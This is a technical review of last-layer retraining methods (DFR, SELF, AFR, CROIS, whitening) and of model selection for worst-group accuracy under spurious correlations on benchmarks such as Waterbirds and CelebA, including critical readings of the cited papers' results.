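| Whole network, Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network, both datasets | 34.7% | 74.6% |

With both datasets, retraining only the last layer gives most of the benefit of training the whole network, and takes minutes on one GPU once the features have been extracted. With Stylized ImageNet alone, it falls far short of the 81.4% shape bias that full training reaches. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that training from scratch is still better for maximizing shape bias.

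### Variants that need fewer group labels

DFR needs a group label for every image it might use to fit the last layer. LaBonte and colleagues propose two ways to do without these labels. One balances only the classes, and the other, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), looks for a small set of informative images. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu and colleagues, gives more weight to images the original network predicts badly. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS) uses group labels, but for far fewer examples than group DRO does.

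| Method | Data for the last layer | Use of group labels | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Validation set | Fitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Class-balanced retraining | Half the validation set | None | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| SELF | 20 to 500 images from half the validation set | Tuning only | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| AFR | 20% of the training set | Tuning only | 90.4% | 82.0% |
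| CROIS | Half the validation set | Fitting and tuning | 90.9% | 88.5% |

#### Class-balanced retraining

This method applies RWY's class-balanced sampling to the held-out data. With $K$ classes and $n_y$ held-out examples of class $y$, the probability of drawing example $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{K\,n_{y_i}}$$

The high score on Waterbirds is weak evidence that group labels are dispensable, because the backgrounds in its validation set are already balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. CelebA is a better test because its groups remain unbalanced. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in its validation set and therefore 3% of a class-balanced sample. Class-balanced retraining on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy 13 points below that of LaBonte and colleagues' own version of DFR. Balancing the classes still helped a great deal, since retraining on the same images without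 it scored 41.9%.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried the method without validation data. They trained a network with class-balanced ERM on 95% of the training set and retrained the last layer on the other 5%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 66.3% for class-balanced ERM on the full training set. They call this a "free lunch" because it needs no extra data or labels. Hill and colleagues later attributed such gains mainly to better group balance in the retraining data.

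They list Waterbirds among the datasets that improved, but accuracy there was 72.4% with this split, against 72.6% for ERM. That is unsurprising, since 5% of the Waterbirds training set contains about three waterbirds on land. The best of four split sizes reached 77.4%.

#### SELF: images on which two models disagree

SELF compares the ERM network $f$ with a second model $g$, such as a copy saved early in training. From the held-out images $X$, it selects the $n$ on which a cost $c$ is highest:

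$$D = \underset{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=n}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{x\in S} c\big(f(x),g(x)\big)$$

In the main version, $c$ is the KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities. The selection needs no labels, so annotators label only the $n$ chosen images, and only by class. SELF then fine-tunes the last layer on these images with balanced classes, starting from the ERM weights.

A simplified linear model shows why disagreement should pick out minority examples. Suppose both models use the same core feature $\phi_{\text{core}}$ and spurious feature $\phi_{\text{sp}}$, the two weights have the same sum in both models, and the weights on the spurious feature are $\beta_f$ and $\beta_g$. The outputs then differ by

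$$|f(x)-g(x)| = |\beta_f-\beta_g|\;\big|\phi_{\text{core}}(x)-\phi_{\text{sp}}(x)\big|$$

The two features have the same sign in a majority example and opposite signs in a minority example. If their sizes are 1 and 0.8, the last factor is 0.2 for the majority example and 1.8 for the minority example. It doesn't matter which model relies more on the spurious feature, whereas Just Train Twice needs a first model that does badly on the minority groups.

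The experiments only partly support this explanation. On CelebA, blond men made up only 2% of the images that SELF selected, compared with 1% of the held-out set. SELF reached 83.9% worst-group accuracy, and choosing the images at random gave 80.2%. The random result had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, so SELF's advantage is uncertain. Selection did make the results much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

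Random selection also beat class-balanced retraining on all the held-out images (73.7%), so part of SELF's advantage must come from something other than the choice of images. It could come from starting with the ERM weights, or from tuning $n$ and the learning rate on group-labelled validation images, which class-balanced retraining does not use.

According to the paper's abstract, SELF needs less than 3% of the held-out class labels. That can't be true of Waterbirds alone, because its held-out half has 600 images, so even the smallest setting, 20 labels, is 3.3%.

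#### Automatic feature reweighting

AFR trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set until convergence and retrains the last layer on the other 20%. Let $\hat p_i$ be the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class of held-out example $i$, and let $\beta_y$ be one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$. The example's weight is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

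AFR computes the weights once and then fits the last layer's parameters $\phi$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi) + \lambda\,\|\phi-\hat\phi\|_2^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\hat\phi$ contains the ERM network's last-layer parameters. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the class weights remain. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat p_i = 0.1$ gets 42 times the weight of an example of the same class with $\hat p_i = 0.95$. At that setting, each of the four Waterbirds groups has between 15% and 31% of the total weight.

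Like Just Train Twice, AFR uses the first network's errors to find minority examples, but it looks in data the network hasn't seen. These errors remain after full training, so there is no need to tune a stopping time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed well above ERM's for every value of the weighting parameter $\gamma$ from 0 to 30. As in other methods that rely on errors, a mislabeled image will still tend to get a high weight.

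On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ balances the groups. Blond women have the second-lowest accuracy and far outnumber blond men, so they receive much of the added weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the most balanced weights that any function of the predictions and class labels could give, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Retraining on the same images with weights based on the true groups reached 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR.

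#### Classifier retraining on independent splits

CROIS is the last-layer form of group DRO mentioned above. With the rest of the network's parameters fixed at $\hat\psi$ after ERM training, it solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{g}\; L_g(\phi,\hat\psi)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss of group $g$ on the group-labelled split. Unlike DFR, it doesn't have to discard examples from the large groups. The scores in the table come from half the validation set, with the other half for choosing the model. In their own comparison, Nguyen and colleagues print Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 88.1% instead of 81.1%, which hides most of CROIS's lead.

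They also reserved part of the training set for retraining the last layer and used the validation set only to select the model. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 90.3% with group labels on 10% of the training set, compared with 88.3% for group DRO with labels on all of it. The difference is about four more blond men classified correctly. On Waterbirds, where 10% of the training set contains only five or six waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was 83.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. It rose to 89.6% with a 30% split.

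## Why last-layer retraining works and when the features fall short

Retraining the last layer can succeed only if the network already represents the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues claim that ERM usually learns such a representation, even when the network's predictions rely on the background.

### Birds without backgrounds

"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on four versions of the Waterbirds training set. Three versions kept the backgrounds, and the fourth showed every bird on plain grey. Each model was then tested on birds against the same grey background.

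| Training images | Worst group, original test images | Worst group, grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds match their background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained at 100% never saw a bird on the wrong background, yet it classifies birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on grey images. (Without backgrounds, the groups differ only by bird, so the last column gives the accuracy of the worse class.)

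Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's class scores for a full image are close to the sum of those for the bird alone and the background alone. A strong background score can therefore outweigh a correct bird score, so the network may misclassify the full image but classify the bird correctly when the background is removed.

A low worst-group score doesn't prove that a network relies on a learned correlation, because unfamiliar scenery evidently lowers accuracy too. The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey images, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds, but it still scores just 75.2% on the original images.

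All four networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may have come from pretraining. Testing what ERM itself learns requires a network without pretraining.

### Decoding the core feature

For that test, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, a set of images that each stack two small pictures. The top half is the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half is the core feature, which is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. The bottom half always matches the label, while the top half matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

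At 100%, a ResNet-20 (a much smaller network than ResNet-50) had a worst-group accuracy of 0% on all three versions. It relied only on the digit in the top half. Blacking out the top half is not a reliable test of what else it learned, because a black square has few white pixels and so looks more like a 1 than a 0.

To decode the core feature, they therefore kept the network fixed, fitted a logistic regression to its final features on group-balanced validation images, and measured the regression's worst-group accuracy on test images. For comparison, they trained and tested another network on images showing only the bottom half. Its accuracy is roughly the best one could expect from the regression.

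With a correlation of 95% or even 99%, the decoded accuracy nearly matched this reference on all three versions. At 100%, accuracy was still high when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but decoding failed for cars and trucks (the MNIST-CIFAR version). Cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, and when the digit predicts every label, learning the difference does little to reduce the training loss.

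This failure matters when the training set has no counterexamples, as with the COVID-19 X-rays, where each diagnosis came from its own source. If the disease is hard to recognise and the source is easy, the features may lack the information a new last layer would need to detect the disease.

### ERM features compared with group DRO features

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tests whether group DRO, which trains the whole network to minimize the worst group's loss, learns better features than ERM. It applies DFR to networks trained in different ways. If group DRO's advantage over ERM comes from better features, it should remain after DFR retrains both networks' last layers.

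On Waterbirds, it did not. ERM scored 68.8% before DFR and 91.1% after it, while group DRO with early stopping scored 90.6% and 90.0%. The final difference of 1.1 points is about seven test images, well within sampling error. They made similar comparisons on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, satellite photographs and chest X-rays. Once every network had a new last layer, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points. (The X-ray training set had no group labels, so the only alternative to ERM there was class reweighting.)

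Other results from Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the last layer. DFR did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite photographs, where the retraining images came from the same later years as the test images. But it greatly improved many group DRO networks that had trained for too long. Worst-group accuracy can therefore collapse late in training while the features remain usable.

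The weight penalty had a similar effect. On CelebA, ERM without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the settings tested, about five points below the best, but the highest after DFR. Strong regularisation helped the original last layer without improving the features.

This is good evidence that group DRO's gains come mostly from how the last layer weights the features. It doesn't show that the two methods learn the same features, since different features can support equally accurate classifiers.

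### Pretraining matters more than the training method

Izmailov and colleagues then kept ERM and varied the network. They trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite photographs and the X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy before DFR also had higher worst-group accuracy after it, and the relation was nearly linear. On the X-rays, DFR rarely improved a model, which suggests that the original last layer already weighted the features well.

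The best scores came from ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. With ERM and DFR, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, above group DRO's usual scores with a ResNet-50, though much of that advantage comes from the stronger network.

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of training on the benchmark, they also fitted last layers to networks that had not been trained on the benchmark's training set. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 again did nearly as well without this training (88.2%) as with it (92.9%). A ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k scored 94.0% without it and 94.3% with it, which is unsurprising because many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k. Training on the benchmark's images helped more on CelebA, where the best score was 88.3% without it and 92.2% with it.

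Networks trained from random initialization did poorly on Waterbirds and the satellite photographs, even after DFR, but came much closer to pretrained networks on CelebA. The claim that ERM learns the core feature therefore does not always hold for small datasets such as Waterbirds.

### Neural collapse or better group balance?

Good features explain why DFR can work on balanced data, but not why LaBonte and colleagues saw gains from retraining on a held-out part of an unbalanced training set. Hill and colleagues tried to explain this result, starting with a hypothesis about neural collapse, the tendency for the features of all training images in a class to converge to the class mean.

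They hypothesized that during ERM, the features collapse to class means determined mostly by majority examples, so the last layer learns a boundary that suits the majority. They also hypothesized that the features of held-out images stay spread out because those images were not used in this training, and that retraining on them moves the last layer towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is better for the minority groups under some conditions.

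To check the first step, they measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero under complete collapse. The matrices would take 150 GiB for a ResNet-50, so the trace was estimated from their products with a few random vectors, which needs about 2.3 MiB.

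The measure fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant on all four standard benchmarks, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on the training and held-out sets were within a factor of ten of each other. The last step of the hypothesis was not supported either, since the retrained layers stayed far from the maximum-margin boundary, as described earlier.

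However, Hill and colleagues apparently measured collapse before the features were averaged over image positions. A ResNet-50's last layer receives 2,048 features, each averaged over a 7 × 7 grid, but they list 100,352, which is 49 times as many. Differences in where birds appear in the images would keep the unaveraged values spread out even if the averages had collapsed, so the result weakens the hypothesis but doesn't rule it out.

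Their evidence for group balance is stronger because they controlled the balance directly. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the ERM training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out images.

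Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Across the balance settings, the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining had an average correlation above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. The CelebA average is the least reliable because one of its five coefficients is only 0.35. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, gave similar results on the two image benchmarks.

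Group balance can't be the only factor, since retraining on balanced subsets of the network's own training data works less well on CelebA than retraining on new data. The balancing method also matters. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, DFR did better on CelebA when it discarded examples than when it repeated or reweighted them, although all three methods give the groups equal influence on average.

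### Methods said to work without group labels

If retraining helps mainly by balancing the groups, a method without group labels has to improve the balance in some other way. Hill and colleagues checked whether two of the methods from the previous section do this.

Class-balanced retraining improves group balance on CelebA because blond men belong to the rare class, and the Waterbirds retraining images already had balanced backgrounds. The baseline was also easier to improve on for CelebA and CivilComments, because LaBonte and colleagues had trained the first network with class-balanced sampling (RWY), which can collapse on these datasets.

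When Hill and colleagues removed class balancing from both stages, retraining did no better than ERM on any of the four benchmarks, within the variation between runs. Retraining was still useful for repairing a badly balanced first stage. On CelebA, class-balanced retraining raised a network trained with poorly chosen class weights to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM network. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features avoids the instability that damages the whole network.

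The results for automatic feature reweighting (AFR) fit this explanation. AFR does well on Waterbirds, where its weights roughly balance the groups, and less well on CelebA, where they can't. The results for selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) don't fit as well, because SELF beat class-balanced retraining on CelebA even though it selected few blond men.

Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels. That's a reasonable expectation, but the limit isn't strict. In their own MultiNLI results, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so an unequal balance would beat DFR's equal one there.

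A practitioner without group labels therefore still needs to know enough about the groups in the data to judge whether class balancing or error-based weights will help. Class balancing helps if the smallest group is in a rare class, and error-based weights help if the first network's errors are concentrated in the small groups.

### Skin images and single neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign in photographs from the ISIC archive. Nearly half the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so one of the four groups is empty. They pasted patches onto malignant images to fill this group for validation and testing, then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on 60 validation images per group.

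| Group | Test images | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 1,658 | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 1,658 | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 479 | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 479 | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM. By the usual definition it rose to only 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

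On images without patches, DFR detected about 103 more malignant lesions but misclassified about 275 more benign ones. The average of the two class accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, so most of the change seems to come from predicting "malignant" more often rather than from recognizing lesions better.

The larger gain was on images with patches, where the same average rose from 82.5% to 97.2%. This result is hard to trust because the patches on malignant images were all pasted in and those on benign images were all real, so the new last layer could have learned to recognise the pasting. It's also unclear how far the ERM network relied on patches, because its accuracy on malignant lesions was about the same with and without them.

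They also inspected which features the retrained layer used. On the skin images, DFR's penalty set 96% of the weights to zero, leaving about 80 of the 2,048 features. On Waterbirds, it set 65% to zero. Each neuron produces one feature, and they plotted where in the image individual neurons were active. Some responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the patch or the edges of the image, and DFR had dropped these. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of them.

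Such mixed neurons can limit a linear layer. Suppose that one feature equals $c + s$, where $c$ is the core signal and $s$ the spurious one. If this is the only feature that carries $c$, any weight on it brings in $s$ as well. But if a second feature equals $s$, the last layer can subtract it and recover $c$ exactly:

$$(c+s) - s = c$$

Keeping a mixed neuron therefore doesn't prove that the classifier still depends on the patch. A stronger test would change the patch and measure the effect on the prediction, as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-ray markers. Le and colleagues show example neurons but don't count how common each kind is. They acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

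### Features from earlier layers

If the later layers of a network discard part of the core feature, an earlier layer might still contain it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) extended DFR to use all the layers. After ordinary ERM training, they joined the features from every layer and fitted a linear classifier on group-balanced data, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They then fitted a new classifier on the features with the largest weights.

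| Dataset | DFR, worst group | All-layer DFR, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% |
| HAM10000 (medical images) | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% |

The results are mixed, despite the abstract's claim of significant improvements on several benchmarks. The gain on medical data is within the variation between runs, and performance on Waterbirds got worse. The CelebA gain amounts to about five more blond men classified correctly and only brings the method up to the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for ordinary DFR.

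Most of the selected features came from the late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. So including earlier layers may occasionally help, but it also gives the classifier access to more spurious features.

A second alternative, which adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers, did no better than DFR on CelebA and much worse on the medical images (53.6%).

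### Whitening the features

Features can also contain the core signal in a form that the last layer tends to neglect. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that this happens when the spurious feature varies more than the core feature. (A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features.)

The cause is the penalty on squared weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$-th main direction of variation, and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The penalty on the original weights is then

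$$\|w\|_2^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

For the same effect on the output, a direction with a variance of 25 adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the squared norm of the weights as one with a variance of 1. If the background varies more than the bird, a classifier trained with a penalty on this norm will tend to use the background. The maximum-margin classifier will tend to do the same because it minimises the same norm.

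Whitening removes the preference for high-variance directions by transforming the features so that every direction has a variance of 1. Standardisation, which DFR uses, rescales each feature separately and keeps the correlations between features, so a hundred features that all follow the background would still form one high-variance direction.

Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced probes to features from networks trained with ERM. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The probes needed no group labels for training or tuning.

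Repeating the tests with two newer transformers (DINO ViT-B/16 for images and DeBERTa-v3-base for text) gave similar results, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA. These tests used three runs per model.

Adding whitening to DFR and AFR helped on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two benchmarks. The Waterbirds result may not carry over to the standard benchmark, because the validation set in this experiment has only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard one. Each balanced subset for DFR therefore has only 52 images, which leaves more room for improvement than usual.

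Their theory also shows a limit. They analyse a model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. The core and spurious features have the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute. After whitening, the weight on the core feature relative to the spurious one, both measured on a common scale, approaches

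$$\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this ratio is 46 when $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ but only 1.7 when $\sigma^2 = 1$. Whitening removes the effect of the spurious feature's scale, but if the core feature is noisy, the spurious one still helps prediction and the classifier still uses it. If the core feature has the higher variance, whitening removes a helpful preference for it.

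### Checking a network's features with a probe

The decoding experiment can also be used to check whether retraining the last layer is likely to be enough. It requires a group-balanced held-out set, separate test images from every group, and some training data without the spurious correlation.

1. Measure the ERM network's worst-group accuracy on the test images.
2. Keep the network fixed, fit a penalised logistic regression to its features on the balanced held-out set, and measure worst-group accuracy on the same test images.
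3. Train a reference network with the same architecture and starting parameters on data without the correlation, and test it on the same images.

On Waterbirds, the ERM network scores about 74%, the probe about 93%, and the reference, a network trained with balanced backgrounds, 91.9%. The probe does as well as the reference, so the ERM network's problem was its last layer. If the probe falls well short of the reference, the features are probably missing something, as in the texture experiment on ImageNet, where a new last layer gave much less shape bias than training the whole network on the same stylised images. The remedy is then a better pretrained network, more counterexamples in training, or retraining the whole network.

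A reference network trained on birds with grey backgrounds scores 75.2% on the original images, so almost any probe would look good by comparison. If the reference trains on images without the spurious part, both it and the probe should be tested on such images. A reference trained on a small balanced subset can also score too low because it had little data.

The probe may also have too little data. Refitting it on half the balanced set is a rough test. If accuracy clearly drops, more labelled images might close part of the gap without changing the features. Fitting the same probe to the pretrained network before fine-tuning shows how much the task's own training set contributed, which was less than five points on Waterbirds.

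## Tuning the method and counting the group labels it needs

Model selection means training networks with different learning rates, penalty strengths and stopping times, then keeping the one with the highest score on validation data. That score is usually worst-group accuracy, so even methods that train without group labels need them for the validation data.

### Settings and search ranges

In the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, ERM has four settings to tune: the learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and stopping epoch. The other methods add their own settings, though DFR needs little tuning of the original network.

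| Method | Settings of its own | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | None | |
| Group DRO | Step size for the group weights, adjustment for group size | Step size often fixed, at 0.01 or 0.1 |
| Learning from Failure | The constant $q$ in the biased network's loss | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Just Train Twice | Epochs $T$ for the first network, weight $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ for its errors | $T$ of 40, 50 or 60 on Waterbirds, 1 or 2 on CelebA |
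| DFR | Penalty on the last layer | Seven values from 0.01 to 1 |

The breadth of the hyperparameter search can affect worst-group accuracy more than the choice of method. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for ERM, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report 79.7%. Both teams fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and selected by worst-group validation accuracy, but Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings. The best of the 50 used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.1, which is not among the three pairs. The wider search is the most likely reason for the 32-point difference. With that search, ERM also scored higher than Just Train Twice, which reached 75.6% in the same experiments, though that gap is within the variation between runs.

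The choice of settings matters less when a method trains with group labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the five best configurations of each method on each benchmark. For the three methods that train with group labels, the test accuracies of those five differed by at most 2.7 points. For the four that train without them, they differed by up to 15.7 points, with the largest gap for class reweighting on CivilComments.

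### Selecting by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods twice, once for worst-group validation accuracy and once for average validation accuracy, to see how much the choice matters. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
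|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Just Train Twice loses 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when it is tuned for average accuracy. This leaves it close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ERM trained to convergence. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and more epochs. A network trained that way can fit every training example, and the extra weight on the error set then has little effect.

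All three methods also score below ERM's 72.6% and 47.2% in the same paper, but the comparison is unfair to them because the ERM figures come from tuning for worst-group accuracy.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues applied the same test to every method, including ERM. The next table gives the losses from selecting by average validation accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks. (The next row of their results gives the losses from weak regularisation, which are easy to confuse with these.)

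| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting (RWY) | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling (SUBY) | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting (RWG) | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling (SUBG) | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

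The order of the methods changes too. Group subsampling overtakes group DRO, and Just Train Twice falls behind ERM.

ERM selected with group labels (73.5%) also beats group DRO selected without them (65.6%), even though group DRO had a group label for every training example. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. The figures support this, but selecting group DRO without group labels is somewhat artificial, because anyone with group labels on the training set could hold out part of it and select on that.

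### How small the validation set can be

Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on smaller and smaller parts of the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets. For each part, the table adds the number of images the rarest group would have if its share stayed the same, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on those images. The standard errors use the binomial formula, assuming true accuracies of 86.7% for waterbirds on land and 81.1% for blond men.

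| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds on land | Standard error | Test result, Waterbirds | Blond men | Standard error | Test result, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 2.9 points | 86.7% | 182 | 2.9 points | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 27 | 6.5 points | 84.0% | 36 | 6.5 points | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 13 | 9.4 points | 86.9% | 18 | 9.2 points | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 7 | 12.8 points | 76.0% | 9 | 13.1 points | 82.2% |

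A tenth of the labels was enough on both datasets. With a twentieth, accuracy fell by 11 points on Waterbirds and held up on CelebA. (The caption of the original table names CelebA as the dataset with the drop, which contradicts the table's own numbers.)

The candidate models probably differed more clearly on CelebA than on Waterbirds, because sampling error is almost the same for both datasets and can't alone explain why they differ. On CelebA, the result is exactly 81.1% for the three larger sizes, which suggests that the same model was selected each time. Luck also plays a part. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the labels gave a better result than a fifth, and Liu and colleagues report only one result per size, with no spread over different random subsets.

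Selecting a model on seven images is unreliable in any case. Suppose one model classifies 87% of waterbirds on land correctly and another 76%, and their errors are independent. On seven images, the worse model would score higher 18% of the time and tie 24% of the time. On 133 images, it would score higher about 1% of the time.

These counts make Waterbirds look better than it otherwise would, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. If that set had the training set's proportions, it would contain only about a tenth as many waterbirds on land.

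The number of images in the rarest group therefore matters more than the total, and an annotator can find those images faster by using the class labels. Finding 100 blond men in CelebA takes about 10,900 sex labels if the images are drawn at random, but about 1,700 if the annotator looks only at people already labelled blond. A few hundred sex labels on the non-blond images would then cover the other two groups, which are both large.

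### Worst-class accuracy

A validation set without group labels still has class labels, so one can select the model with the highest worst-class accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this criterion in a study of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, *Change is Hard*.

They used worst-class accuracy, among other scores, to decide when to stop training. For each run, they compared the worst-group test accuracy at the chosen stopping point with the best the run reached. Over the 12 datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 2.4 points on average, and selecting by average accuracy lost 10.2. The gap was wider on the six datasets featured in the main text, where the losses were 1.8 and 15.0 points. The table shows eight of the 12 datasets, with the difference in size between the largest and smallest class as a share of the training set.

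| Dataset | Difference in class size | Loss, worst-class accuracy | Loss, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 80 points | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 81 points | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 70 points | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 65 points | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 54 points | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 97 points | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| MultiNLI | 0.1 points | 1.9 | 3.7 |
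| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 13 points | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy helps most on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where the classes are very unequal in size but the attribute is almost uncorrelated with the label. This mainly prevents choosing a model that neglects the rare class. On MultiNLI and MetaShift, where the classes are closer in size, it has little advantage over selecting by average accuracy.

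Class accuracy can help with a spurious attribute, as in CelebA, where the smallest group, blond men, belongs to the rare class. A network that predicts "blond" more readily gets more blond women and blond men right, so accuracy on the class and accuracy on the group usually rise together.

But the link is weak, because blond men are only 6% of the blond people in the validation set. Liu and colleagues' ERM network classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women correctly, for a class accuracy of about 86.6%. A network that classified 80% of the men and 87.0% of the women correctly would have the same class accuracy. Selecting by worst-class accuracy could not distinguish the two networks, although their worst-group accuracies differ by 33 points.

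Worst-class accuracy fails when the spurious attribute predicts both classes well. In CXRMultisite, 90% of patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of healthy patients come from another. A rule based only on the hospital therefore has a worst-class accuracy of 90% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. This dataset has the most unequal classes in the table, yet it gains only 1.3 points from the switch to worst-class accuracy.

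Waterbirds has the same structure, and the score works there only because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. For Liu and colleagues' ERM network, worst-class accuracy would be about 84% on a set with balanced backgrounds, because half the waterbirds are on land. On a validation set with the training set's proportions, it would be about 95% and would barely reflect the network's 72.6% accuracy on waterbirds on land. The small loss on Waterbirds therefore still depends on group information, since someone had to know the backgrounds to balance them.

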